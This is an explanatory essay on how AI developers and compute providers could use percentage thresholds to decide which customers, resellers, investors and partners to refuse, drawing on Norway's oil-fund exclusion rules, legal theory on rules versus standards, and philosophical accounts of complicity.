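# Percentage thresholds for deciding which customers and partners frontier AI developers refuse

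## What a percentage rule measures, and who would apply it

A percentage threshold is a rule under which one organisation stops dealing with another once a measured share, usually of revenue, reaches a set level. Investors use such rules to decide which companies not to own. Until November 2025, for example, the Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) allowed the state investment fund, the Government Pension Fund Global (the Norwegian fund), to drop a mining company or power producer that took 30 per cent or more of its income from thermal coal. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, and compute providers, which rent out the data-centre computing power used to train and run those models, could in principle choose whom they serve in the same way.

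Suppose a software company asks to use a developer's model. Most of the company's income comes from record-keeping software for city governments. It also sells police forces a tool that tracks people by their faces, and one of the buyers is the interior ministry of a state that jails its critics. That state's investment fund holds some of the company's shares. Before deciding whether to refuse every applicant above a fixed percentage, the developer has to choose what the percentage measures. It could be the share of the company's income that comes from the face-tracking tool, the share that comes from the ministry, or the share of the company that the state's fund owns.

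### Four percentages

Exposure is the general word for how far a company is involved in an activity, or with a state, that a rule is concerned with. At least four percentages can express it, and people slide from one to another without noticing. For the invented software company they come out like this:

| Percentage | How to work it out | The invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's revenue share | Revenue from the named activity, divided by the customer's total revenue | $60m from face tracking out of $400m: 15 per cent |
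| Ownership share | Shares that barred parties hold, divided by all the customer's shares | The state fund holds 20m of 100m shares: 20 per cent |
| Usage share | The customer's use of the model for the named purpose, divided by all its use of the model | $1.6m of a $2m yearly bill goes on face tracking: 80 per cent |
| Developer's own revenue share | Payments from all customers in the barred category, divided by the developer's total revenue | Surveillance sellers together pay $40m out of $4bn: 1 per cent |

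A developer with a 30 per cent threshold would refuse this company based on its usage share but accept it based on any of the other shares.

A revenue threshold is a rule that acts on the share of a customer's revenue that comes from a given activity. The figures come from company accounts, so an outsider can often check them if the accounts show the activity separately. The result can depend heavily on which company's accounts are used. If the face-tracking business were in a separate subsidiary, it would still account for 15 per cent of the group's revenue, but 100 per cent of the subsidiary's. The Norwegian coal rule covered companies' own business and business "consolidated through entities they control", which suits an investor, who typically buys shares in the listed group. A supplier signs a contract with one legal entity, and has to decide whether to look at that entity alone or also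 at its parent companies.

A revenue share also doesn't show how large an activity is. Face-tracking sales of $60m are only 0.2 per cent of revenue at a conglomerate with $30bn, though they buy as many cameras as the same sales at a smaller company. An absolute threshold excludes a company once the activity reaches a set size in dollars or tonnes, whatever its share of the business, so it treats both sellers alike.

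An ownership threshold excludes a company once barred parties own a set share of it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies one to its customers. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) covers entities more than 50 per cent owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies headquartered where Anthropic does not offer its products. Applying "indirectly" requires a method for counting ownership through intermediate companies. If a barred company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 60 per cent of the applicant, multiplying the shares gives 36 per cent, which is under half. Tracing control link by link instead shows that the barred company can outvote all the other owners at both steps.

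A shareholder's share of a company's capital can also differ from its share of the votes, as at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing with which a US company registers its shares for public sale, describes a single Class F share, for a company of the co-founders, that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no economic rights. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, have the economic rights of ordinary shares but almost no votes. Who owns more than half of such a company therefore depends on whether ownership is measured by capital or by votes.

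The usage share is the part of a customer's use of an AI service, or of computing power, that serves a named purpose. Developers can readily find a customer's total use, because they meter most of what they sell. Anthropic's customers paid about $3.8bn in usage-based charges in 2025 and $789m in subscriptions, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's share offering. The use that serves the named purpose is harder to measure. An invoice shows the number of tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure use, and someone has to judge which of them went on a purpose such as face tracking.

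Investors have almost no counterpart to this figure, since a shareholder's money is not tied to any one product. The closest equivalent in the Norwegian guidelines is an exemption for green bonds, which companies issue to borrow money for environmental projects. The fund could still hold an excluded coal company's green bonds if they appeared in a green bond index or a recognised third party had verified them. This permission also depended on what the money was for, and the fund relied on someone outside the company to confirm that purpose.

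The share of a developer's own revenue that comes from a category of buyers measures how much the developer depends on them. This share, which can be large, is relevant to a different worry, that a company will find it hard to refuse customers it depends on. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account of what Reuters found in Anthropic's confidential prospectus, that two unnamed customers each accounted for 12 per cent of the company's 2025 revenue. Sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds made up 47 per cent.

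Even the 47 per cent figure depends on an accounting choice. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through the two cloud providers as revenue and records the providers' cut, which Reuters put at about $351m, as a cost. OpenAI, its main rival, has told investors that this practice inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. Subtracting the cut from both the numerator and the denominator lowers the share to about 43 per cent, so it would exceed a 45 per cent limit under Anthropic's method but not under the alternative.

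A contract's percentage of revenue also falls as the developer grows, even if the work stays the same. A military contract worth $46m a year would have been 1 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6bn. The company took in $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and six months of the same contract would have been about 0.14 per cent of that.

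### Products, conduct and final use

All of these fractions except the ownership share need a named activity or purpose in the numerator, and some activities are much easier to count than others. A product-based criterion excludes companies for what they make or sell. The Norwegian guidelines excluded producers of tobacco, recreational cannabis, and weapons such as nuclear arms and cluster munitions. These bans had no minimum share, so making any of the weapons at all was enough for exclusion. Only the coal criterion set a percentage. But a percentage is possible for any product, because companies record their sales.

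Under a conduct-based criterion, an assessor judges case by case what a company does or contributes to. The guidelines listed eight such grounds, among them serious or systematic human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. The test for each was whether there was "an unacceptable risk" that the company contributed to the wrong or was responsible for it. None of the eight used a percentage, and one would be hard to set because company accounts don't list income from corruption, for example. The decision-maker could weigh how likely further violations were, how severe the violations were, how closely the company was connected with them, and whether it was doing what could be expected of it to reduce the risk.

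"Contributes" is hard to interpret. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Council on Ethics, the independent body that assesses companies against the Norwegian fund's ethical guidelines, explains how two government committees read it. The Graver Committee held that an investor is complicit only if the act was reasonably foreseeable and a systematic connection or causal link ties the company's operations to it. The Mestad Committee later took "contribution" in its everyday sense and included violations in a company's supply chain. That extension covers the firms a company buys from, but an AI developer has to worry about what its buyers do.

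Two of the conduct-based criteria do depend on a company's customers, and both concern arms sales. One covered the sale of weapons to states in armed conflict that use them in serious and systematic breach of the rules on the conduct of hostilities. It depends on the weapons' end use, so an assessor has to find out what the buyer did with them. The other covered the sale of weapons or military materiel to states whose government bonds the fund was restricted from buying. It depends on the end user, so an assessor needs only the buyer's name and a list of states.

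With AI models, the end user and the end use can raise different levels of concern. An abusive state's interior ministry is a troubling end user, but using a model to translate tax forms is harmless. A private contractor in a democracy is a less troubling end user, but using the same model to pick faces out of a protest is harmful. A rule based on the share of revenue from listed states would catch the ministry's suppliers and miss the contractor.

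### Customers, resellers, investors and partners

Who counts as a customer depends on how AI developers sell their models. A direct customer has a contract with the AI developer and uses the model in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's own software call the model. According to Sacra, a private research firm, software developers get access to Claude through Anthropic's API or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, then build it into their own products. So even a direct customer may have thousands of end users whom Anthropic never deals with.

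A reseller sells other people access to a developer's models through its own platform, and may also bill them. According to 龙, Amazon and Google were collecting 60 per cent of the $909m that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. An investor supplies capital in return for a stake. A development partner works with the developer to build or adapt a model or product, and may receive early versions, engineers' time or technical knowledge that ordinary customers don't get.

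One company can be a developer's investor, supplier and reseller at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74bn on paper in April 2026. Anthropic has also committed to spend more than $100bn on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade, and Amazon sells Claude to its own business customers through its Bedrock service. A developer that decided to "refuse" such a company would have to say which of these dealings it meant to end.

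Refusal also works differently in each case. The developer refuses a direct customer by closing the account. With a reseller, it either stops selling through that channel or gets the reseller to apply the rule to buyers the developer does not know. It has to decline an investor's money before the deal, since it cannot simply cut off an existing shareholder. A development partner keeps whatever it has learned even after the developer ends the partnership.

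Developers and compute providers also differ in how long their contracts last. 龙 notes that most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut or stop their spending at any time. Computing power, by contrast, is often sold under very long commitments. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put Anthropic's commitments at $518bn, most of which it cannot cancel. A developer that acts when a customer crosses a threshold may lose a few months of metered income. A compute provider whose customer crosses one in the third year of a ten-year deal may have no way out unless the contract provides for it.

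In all these dealings, the seller would gather its figures through a know-your-customer check, verifying who the customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, before or while serving it.

### Who recommends and who decides

An investment ethics council assesses companies against an investor's ethical criteria and advises the investor on which ones to drop. Before November 2025, Norway split this work between three institutions. The Ministry of Finance wrote the guidelines, which the government and parliament endorsed, according to the ministry's *Ethical guidelines* page. It also set the Council on Ethics' budget and appointed its five members for four-year terms, from nominations by Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund. The Council investigated companies and made recommendations, and the Executive Board of Norges Bank made the decisions.

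In cases under a conduct-based criterion, the Council took up companies on its own initiative or at the Bank's request, wrote to them with questions, and sent any company it proposed to act against a draft of the recommendation for comment. The Bank then had to consider whether using its rights as a shareholder to press the company to change might work better than selling its shares. If the Bank was unsure whether grounds for exclusion existed, or how things would develop, it could put the company under observation, which meant watching and reassessing it without excluding it. The Bank published its decisions, and the Council published its reasons.

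The Council worked slowly and carefully with a small staff. Its secretariat began 2025 with nine employees. That year the Council worked on 363 companies, out of the roughly 7,200 in which the fund held shares at year-end, and issued 19 recommendations. The Bank could act without the Council's recommendation only on coal and unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions. By the end of 2025 it had excluded 65 companies over coal on its own initiative and 115 companies on the Council's recommendation. The coal criterion was the one with numerical thresholds, which is probably why the Bank could apply it alone.

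Interim rules have suspended both recommendations and exclusions since 7 November 2025. In October 2026 a government-appointed committee proposed that the Council on Ethics assess risks and leave the choice of measure to Norges Bank (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026).

A developer or compute provider with a percentage rule would likewise need people to write the criteria, collect the figures, hear the applicant's objections and decide. By default, its own employees would do all of this, and the company would earn money from each approval. Anthropic has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Under the share filing, the trustees can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the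 board. They could therefore influence which customers the company serves, but only as far as the directors they choose take up the question.

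## Theory: when a number is a good reason to refuse

A developer that wants to keep its model out of abusive surveillance could tell its staff to refuse any company that takes 30 per cent or more of its revenue from surveillance tools. Or it could tell them to refuse any company likely to use the model for abuse, and let them judge which companies those are. Lawyers call the first instruction a rule and the second a standard.

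*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Whoever writes a rule decides its content before anyone acts, while an official decides a standard's content afterwards, when judging whether it covers what someone did. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more each time somebody applies them, so which is cheaper depends largely on the number of cases.

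Suppose a revenue rule takes a developer 2,000 hours to write and half an hour per applicant to apply, while judging case by case takes 200 hours to set up and 20 hours per applicant. The rule takes less time in total from the 93rd applicant onward. With 50,000 applicants, it takes 27,000 hours, while case-by-case judgement takes about a million, a year's work for more than 500 people. (Norway's Council on Ethics could judge case by case partly because it took up so few companies.) The gap would be smaller in practice because no developer would spend 20 hours on a bakery, but a policy of approving bakeries without review is itself a rule.

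A rule is more predictable than a standard because its content is set in advance. A company with 35 per cent of its revenue in surveillance can read a 30 per cent rule, see that it is over the limit, and decide whether to sell its surveillance unit. Under a standard, it has to guess whether it would be refused or pay a lawyer for an opinion. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law wants when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

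A rule also gives two companies with the same share the same answer, whichever employee handles the file. It leaves a salesperson who wants to keep a large account with little to argue about, because a share of 41 per cent in audited accounts is fixed, whereas a judgement about likely abuse can always take in one more consideration. People can still lobby over the drafting of the rule, for example over whether traffic cameras count as surveillance, but that happens once and before more witnesses. Coenen (2014), writing about the US Supreme Court's choice between rules and case-by-case judgement, lists the drawbacks of rules as rigidity, inflexibility and "arbitrary-seeming outcomes".

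### Mistakes on both sides of the line

A minimum driving age of 16 is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, though some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some 40-year-olds do not. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) uses the driving age to show that a rule is a generalisation officials follow even in cases where it serves its purpose badly. If they set the age aside whenever they met a sensible 15-year-old, it would only be a rule of thumb.

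A 30 per cent surveillance threshold leads to the same two kinds of error. A developer applying it would refuse a company that sells traffic cameras to well-run cities, and would serve a conglomerate whose small security unit sells phone-hacking tools to a secret police force. Anyone who follows the rule will knowingly decide some cases wrongly.

Schauer answers that people who depart from rules also make mistakes, including mistakes about when to depart. He argues that it can't be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. He adds in a footnote that procedures should be compared by the frequency of their mistakes multiplied by the harm those mistakes do. In an invented case, 40 of 1,000 applicants would misuse the model, and serving one of them does five times as much harm as refusing a harmless company, so one mistake of the first kind counts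 as much as five of the second.

| Method | Abusers served | Harmless companies refused | Mistakes | Harm (5 per abuser served, 1 per harmless company refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent rule | 12 | 8 | 20 | 68 |
| Careful reviewers | 6 | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| Reviewers under sales pressure | 18 | 2 | 20 | 92 |

Careful reviewers do better than the rule on every measure. Reviewers under sales pressure make exactly as many mistakes as the rule, but theirs are the more harmful kind, serving abusers, because the sales team pushes them to approve customers. If refusing a harmless company instead did five times as much harm as serving an abuser, the harm score would be 52 for the rule and 28 for the pressured reviewers. Sales pressure is therefore a reason for a threshold only where wrongly serving someone is clearly the worse error. That is plausible for face tracking and much less plausible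 for translation.

Schauer thinks predictability and certainty, two of the usual arguments for rules, are overstated. He puts more weight on how rules limit the power of the people applying them. An officer enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour limit can measure a car's speed but can't decide what speed is unlawful, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" can decide that too. A threshold would likewise let a developer's account managers work out the percentage but not decide how much surveillance is too much.

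On Schauer's account, rules do little when the same person makes and applies them, which may be awkward for AI companies. If a chief executive can raise the threshold on the day a large customer crosses it, the number constrains the sales team but nobody above it. In Norway, the Ministry of Finance wrote the coal threshold and the central bank applied it. A developer could get part of the same effect by leaving changes to its board or outside trustees, and by prohibiting changes from applying to customers already under review.

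Schauer uses "presumption" for an approach between strict rules and free judgement. The decision-maker follows the rule unless there is a very strong reason not to, and a slightly better result in the case at hand is not enough. He thinks American judges mostly treat legal rules this way. He also notes that people more readily accept letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs" sign than using the sign to keep out bears. For a developer, the equivalent of admitting the guide dog is serving a company over the threshold, and this is the exception that earns money. A developer that adopts a presumption therefore has reason to make it harder to approve a company above the threshold than to refuse one below it.

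### 29.9 and 30.0 per cent

The standard complaint about any percentage threshold is that the difference between 29.9% and 30.0% is not morally relevant. One company loses access to a model while a nearly identical one keeps it, because of a difference that a late invoice could produce.

Companies just above and just below a threshold don't differ in any relevant way. But the same is true of companies that get 29.8% and 29.9% of their revenue from surveillance, and 1,000 such steps lead from a company with no surveillance revenue to one that sells nothing else. If the lack of a difference at each step forbade drawing a line, developers would have to treat those two companies alike. So the objection can only be to choosing one point when a neighbouring point would have done as well. The usual reply accepts that the exact point is arbitrary, but holds that drawing a line somewhere is still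 justified because without one a developer's decisions are slower, less equal and more easily influenced.

A percentage threshold is most arbitrary for companies close to it, but mistakes about those companies also do the least expected harm. Let *p* be the probability that a company would misuse the model, *H* the harm of serving a company that does, and *L* the harm of refusing one that would not. Refusing is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, that is, when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *H*). If *H* is five times *L*, the developer should refuse once the probability passes one in six. Suppose the probability of misuse rises with the revenue share and reaches one in six at about 30 per cent. Serving and refusing a company near 30 per cent then carry almost the same expected harm, so putting it on the wrong side of the line adds little expected harm. At 60 per cent,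 where the probability might be one in two, serving the company carries an expected harm of 2.5*L*, against 0.5*L* for refusing it.

This reasoning counts total harm, and the company at 30.0 per cent can fairly object that it bears the whole loss itself. A developer could make the cutoff less abrupt by giving companies between 20 and 40 per cent a limited service, such as one without image analysis, or by monitoring them. Each band would still have cutoffs, but crossing one would make less difference to a company.

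Someone can defend fixed lines in general without defending a badly drawn one. Schauer describes *United States v. Locke*, a 1985 case about a statute that required filing "before December 31". The owners of a mining claim filed on 31 December, and the Supreme Court held them to the wording, though he thinks the drafters had obviously made a mistake. The decision drew dissents and criticism.

The defence of arbitrary lines depends on nobody having had a reason to prefer one point to its neighbours, so it does not justify a line chosen to spare a particular firm. Suppose a developer's largest customer gets 27 per cent of its revenue from surveillance, and the developer sets a limit of 30 per cent to keep that customer, a reason that has nothing to do with abuse. Outsiders will rarely find written proof of this, but they can ask whether the developer settled the number before it looked at its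 customer list, and whether it would have kept the number if the customer's share had been 31 per cent.

The reply also justifies only a choice between nearby numbers, such as 30 over 28 or 32, where any of the three would do. The choice between 5 and 30 changes how a large group of companies is treated, so whoever picks either number needs an argument about how probability and harm change between them.

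Some percentages are barely arbitrary. Anthropic's ownership threshold is more than half, the point at which control of a company normally changes hands. Revenue has no similar natural cutoff, because a company's surveillance division doesn't gain control of the company when it reaches half of sales.

The percentage may also measure the wrong thing, and then changing the number won't fix the threshold. Whether revenue share is the wrong measure depends on why the developer is refusing.

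### What makes someone complicit

When a developer refuses a customer, the reason is usually that it doesn't want a part in the customer's wrongdoing. Philosophers disagree about how one party comes to have a part in another's wrong.

Christopher Kutz's book *Complicity* bases accountability on the intention to take part. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 aircrew took part. The city would still have burned without any one of them, so none of them can identify a portion of the harm that he alone caused. Kutz (2000), in *Problematic Accountability*, still holds them accountable because each intentionally took part in what they did together. He applies the idea wherever people join in a common pursuit, "from conspiracy to contract to employment". Taking part intentionally is only the threshold, though. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*,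 then asks what people owe when they don't know who else is involved, or refuse to see what their work adds up to.

On Kutz's view, revenue share has some use as evidence of what the common pursuit is. Someone who buys shares in a company that gets 90 per cent of its sales from spyware has joined a spyware business, but that description would be odd if the figure were 2 per cent. Revenue share doesn't measure how much the shareholder contributes, but Kutz's view doesn't require it to.

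A supplier fits less easily, because a developer that sells a general-purpose model perhaps shares with its customer only the aim of getting text processed. Kutz discusses facilitation, which is helping with a wrong without aiming at it, in a separate chapter because the facilitator doesn't intend to take part. One of his cases is close to a supplier's. In an extract posted by the blogger georgia15, a gun dealer skips the required check of a customer's police record, the customer's gang robs a bank, and a guard dies. Kutz asks whether the "they" who robbed the bank includes the dealer.

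Other writers have extended the account. Lawson (2013) replaces the intention to take part with knowing participation, and blames people for collective harms whether or not their contribution had any effect. A developer that knew what its customer was doing could then be to blame even if it had no interest in the result. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, traces complicity to taking part in a organisation's practices through a professional role that depends on the organisation's principles. That might cover an engineer whom a developer sends to work inside a customer's surveillance unit, but it would not cover someone who answers the developer's billing queries.

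In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out to distinguish the many ways of being involved in other people's wrongs. Their later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. People who carry out the wrong together are more than complicit, while people whose connection with it has no causal effect are less than complicit, even if they associate with the wrongdoers.

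The web essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies these categories to technology. A researcher who improves a face recognition algorithm contributes to later harms but may bear no blame for them. Consultants who adapt and install a biometric database so that an oppressive government can track innocent people are partners in the wrong. By that reasoning, an AI developer whose staff tune a model for an interior ministry's watchlist is in the same position as the consultants, whatever share of anyone's revenue the project represents.

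The essay also gives their assessment of blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Badness is how wrong the main act is. Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew the act was wrong. Contribution depends on factors such as how central the help was, how close it was to the harm in the chain of causes, and whether the helper could reverse it. Shared purpose is how far the helper wanted what the wrongdoer wanted. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but has zero responsibility, and so zero blame.

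In an invented example, a company earns 90 per cent of its revenue from face tracking and uses a developer's model to pick out protesters for arrest. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1. With responsibility at 1, badness at 0.9, contribution at 0.6 and no shared purpose, the developer's blame is 0.54. If the company used the model only to run its payroll, contribution would fall to 0.05 and blame to 0.045, a twelfth as much. The revenue share is 90 per cent in both cases and is not part of the calculation.

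A developer may object that its sale made no difference because the company would have bought a rival's model anyway. For Kutz this is no defence, as the aircrew example shows. Under the causal account it reduces the developer's blame but doesn't remove it, because help that is necessary on only some of the paths to the harm still counts as a contribution, though a less central one. The developer's sale was still part of how the harm came about, even if a rival would have made the sale instead.

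### From shareholder to supplier

Suppose Company A has annual revenue of $100bn, 2 per cent of it from arms, and Company B has annual revenue of $50m, 90 per cent of it from arms. A sells $2bn of arms a year and B sells $45m. An investor with a 30 per cent threshold for arms revenue would drop B and keep A, though A's arms business is about 44 times as large.

This makes some sense for a shareholder, because a share is a claim on the whole company, and nobody can buy A without its arms division or B without its small civilian line. If invested money backs each business in proportion to its sales, $1,000 in A puts $20 behind arms and $1,000 in B puts $900 behind them. Revenue share is therefore a sensible measure for an investor who cares what each dollar supports, though an absolute threshold would be better for one who cares about the total quantity of arms in the world.

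An investor backs a whole company, while a supplier provides a capability for particular uses. Suppose company A pays a developer $40m a year, including $4m for its arms division's work on missile guidance software. Company B pays $200,000, of which $10,000 is for weapon design and the rest for bookkeeping and safety manuals. A developer that applied the investor's threshold would refuse B and keep A, turning away $10,000 of weapons work while continuing $4m of it. Even if B spent the whole $200,000 on weapon design, the developer would be refusing only a twentieth as much weapons work as it supplied to A.

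Unlike a shareholder, a developer can also refuse part of a company. It can close the arms division's account and keep serving A's hospitals or railways, or write a contract that forbids the weapons work. Investors have few similar options beyond the green bond exemption. When a supplier can separate the uses of its product, judging a customer by its overall mix of business is less precise than restricting particular uses.

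On the causal account of complicity, then, a supplier should look at how customers use its product. The participation account leads to much the same conclusion, because the supplier takes part in the project that its product serves. Revenue share would matter directly only if selling to a company were like owning part of it. That is roughly true when a developer takes a stake in a customer or builds a joint business with it, and in those cases the investor's rule applies with little change.

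### Money moves, and use is hard to see

Defenders of company-wide shares have a good reply, which is that a company can spend what it saves in one area on another. Suppose the developer's model saves B $1m on bookkeeping. If B divides the saving in the same proportions as its revenue, $900,000 goes to arms. The same saving at A would put $20,000 there. On that assumption, even harmless help to a company that mostly makes weapons mostly supports weapons-making, and multiplying the saving by the arms share of revenue is the right way to estimate how much goes to arms.

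This argument would also implicate the electricity company and the office cleaners, who save B money or make its work possible, though few people think them complicit in its missiles. Lepora and Goodin's account can explain why they are not, since their help is far from the harm in the chain of causes and B could easily get it elsewhere. An AI developer is somewhere between the cleaners and the maker of a guidance chip. The money argument should be stronger when the saving is larger relative to the customer's budget, and it is strongest for a young company that could not survive without cheap access to the model.

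A customer can also use a tool for work other than what it was bought for. An account that the personnel department opened can end up with the engineers, and a model that drafts safety manuals can draft test procedures for warheads without any change to the contract. A shift to weapons work is more likely at B, where most of the people who might borrow the account work on arms, than at A, where hardly any do.

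The strongest point is that the supplier often can't see how customers use what it supplies. A developer may see only text passing through a reseller, and a compute provider usually sees less. Schauer describes a second kind of presumption, about facts, that fits this situation. If one thing is true, we proceed as if another were too, until there is enough reason to think otherwise. If 90 per cent of a company's business is arms, a developer could presume that the company wants the model for arms and leave the company to show otherwise.

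Ignorance is also a poor excuse when the facts were easy to find. In passages that georgia15 copied from the book in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, the responsibility factor covers what helpers could and should have known as well as what they did know, but it doesn't require them to know what was impossible to find out. Kutz's gun dealer failed on this factor. Company accounts are often public, so a developer that sells to a company with 90 per cent of its sales in spyware can't plausibly claim it didn't know. Of the four factors in the formula, a revenue share bears mainly on responsibility.

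Even so, the presumption doesn't justify the investor's rule. A supplier that cannot see how its product is used, and cares how much arms work it supports, should multiply the share of the customer's revenue that comes from arms by the size of the customer's account. If hidden use follows the company mix, the developer should expect $800,000 of arms work from A (2 per cent of a $40m account) and $180,000 from B (90 per cent of a $200,000 account), so A is still the larger problem.

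The assumption that a customer's use of AI follows its revenue mix is also much safer for B than for A. Companies don't buy AI in proportion to their sales. A conglomerate with 2 per cent of its revenue in surveillance may want a face-matching model for that 2 per cent, since its cement plants have no use for one. A high revenue share is therefore a fair reason to suspect the use, but a low share is weak evidence that the use is innocent, particularly when the product suits the activity that worries the developer. Investors' thresholds usually exclude companies above the line and do nothing about those below it, which treats a low share as stronger evidence than it is.

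A developer could instead use the share to decide which companies must prove what the model is for. A company above the line would get no service until it did so, through a separate account, records of use or an outside auditor. Checking that proof would again take judgement and something like 20 hours per applicant, the time the rule was meant to save, but only for the few companies above the line that want the service enough to ask. The developer would still have to consider whether a product suits a company below the line. For example, it would need to question a cement-maker with a small security unit about a request for face matching, but not about one for translation.

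## Rule texts: how investors wrote and justified their thresholds

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies from the Government Pension Fund* (2021) combine a flat ban, a percentage threshold and an open standard in one short list of criteria. The wording below is from this version, which applied until November 2025.

| | Banned weapons, tobacco, recreational cannabis | Thermal coal | Human rights, war, environment, corruption |
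|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The fund "shall not be invested" | Observation or exclusion "may be decided" | Companies "may be excluded or placed under observation" |
| Trigger | Any production, by the company or an entity it controls | 30 per cent or more of income, or 30 per cent or more of operations | "An unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to the violation or is responsible for it |
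| What remains to judge | Whether something counts as the product | Whether the company's plans will change the share | How serious the violation is and how closely the company is connected with it |

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) keep the same criteria for the narrower purpose of identifying companies that Norges Bank might engage with as a shareholder.

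### Any amount: weapons, tobacco and cannabis

The listed weapons include nuclear, chemical and biological arms, anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The ministry chose them because they "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". If making such a weapon is wrong in itself, a percentage threshold would only have exempted the largest and most diversified manufacturers.

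A flat ban also suits products that are easy to recognise. The Council on Ethics noted in *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020) that tobacco has its own sub-sector in the industry classification of the index provider FTSE, although some tobacco producers are classified in other sectors. In *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*, the Council wrote that exclusions for banned products followed "almost automatically" from the politicians' instructions.

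Under a flat ban, the hard cases are about what counts as the product. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and the Council thought that excluding the producers of all of them would be far-reaching and very difficult in practice, so the ban covers only "key components". For years the Council did not think that building submarines for nuclear missiles was enough for exclusion. In 2017 it hired a nuclear weapons expert to advise on what the ban should cover, and in 2021 politicians settled the matter by including delivery systems.

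Companies have not been excluded for making products that can be used in nuclear weapons but also have other uses. The government committee that reviewed the guidelines in 2020, led by the law professor Ola Mestad, wanted to keep that practice but allowed for exceptions if such products became more common. The Council interpreted the exceptions as covering products whose dual use significantly raises the risk that they end up in nuclear weapons.

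A frontier model is a dual-use product in this sense, so an AI developer would soon face these drafting problems. It could easily refuse every maker of cluster munitions, because the product has few makers and no civilian version. A flat ban on "surveillance" would be too broad, since it would cover every firm that installs cameras in shops. The ban would need a narrower category, such as software for breaking into phones, and someone would still have to decide whether that includes the tools forensic laboratories use under court order.

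The Mestad Committee also proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons to the list. *Values and Responsibility* (2020), the Norwegian government's English summary of the committee's report, argues that such weapons let machines decide to use force as well as carry it out. The committee accepted that future systems might learn to tell soldiers from civilians as the laws of war require, but still objected because the weapons would weaken accountability, leaving no person answerable for a particular killing. The Council supported the proposal, but the ministry left these weapons out of its 2021 list.

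### Where the 30 per cent came from

Coal was harder to ban outright because Norwegians did not all agree that producing it was wrong. In April 2014 the finance ministry appointed an expert group on the fund's coal and oil holdings. The ministry asked it whether excluding such companies would work better than influencing them as a shareholder, and what the exclusion criteria might be.

The group published its report that December. Venstre (2015), Norway's Liberal Party, quotes the group's view that producing energy and emitting carbon dioxide cannot in themselves be said to conflict with generally accepted ethical norms. The group advised against automatically excluding all coal and oil producers, and suggested a ground for excluding individual companies whose acts or omissions severely harmed the climate. The ministry had asked for a rule, as defined earlier, but the group recommended a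 standard. Venstre complained that the report contained no trace of the criteria the group had been asked for.

The government sided with its experts. According to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond i 2014* (2015), the parliamentary finance committee's report, the ministry planned a new conduct-based criterion for greenhouse gas emissions but no numerical limit on coal.

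Yngve Slyngstad, who ran the fund, had meanwhile told the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv that pure coal producers were a small sector and the fund could easily sell all of them. But if politicians wanted to treat coal like tobacco, he said, somebody had to define it first. Tobacco companies are easy to identify, whereas many electricity companies generate power from some coal as well as gas, water and wind. The percentage threshold provides a definition by setting how much coal makes a company a coal company.

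Venstre's own proposal, from April 2015, shows the number doing exactly this job. The party wanted the guidelines to bar any company that "extracts coal or produces power from coal", with no percentage in the rule itself. A separate list then explained which companies that meant:

- mining companies with more than 25 per cent of their income from coal extraction, or with more than 20 million tonnes of coal a year
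- power companies with more than 25 per cent of their generation from coal
- companies that turned coal into gas or liquid fuel, or planned to
- any company with at least 25 per cent of its income or its energy use from coal.

Venstre gave no reason for choosing 25, and it admitted that it had no full overview of how many companies or how much money its criteria would affect.

The parties settled on a different figure within weeks. Aftenposten's *The Pension Fund will be out of coal companies* (2015) reported on 27 May that the finance committee had agreed the fund should divest from companies with more than 30 per cent of their revenue, or of their business, in coal. Every party backed the agreement, so the plenary vote on 5 June seemed certain to pass. The criterion took effect in 2016.

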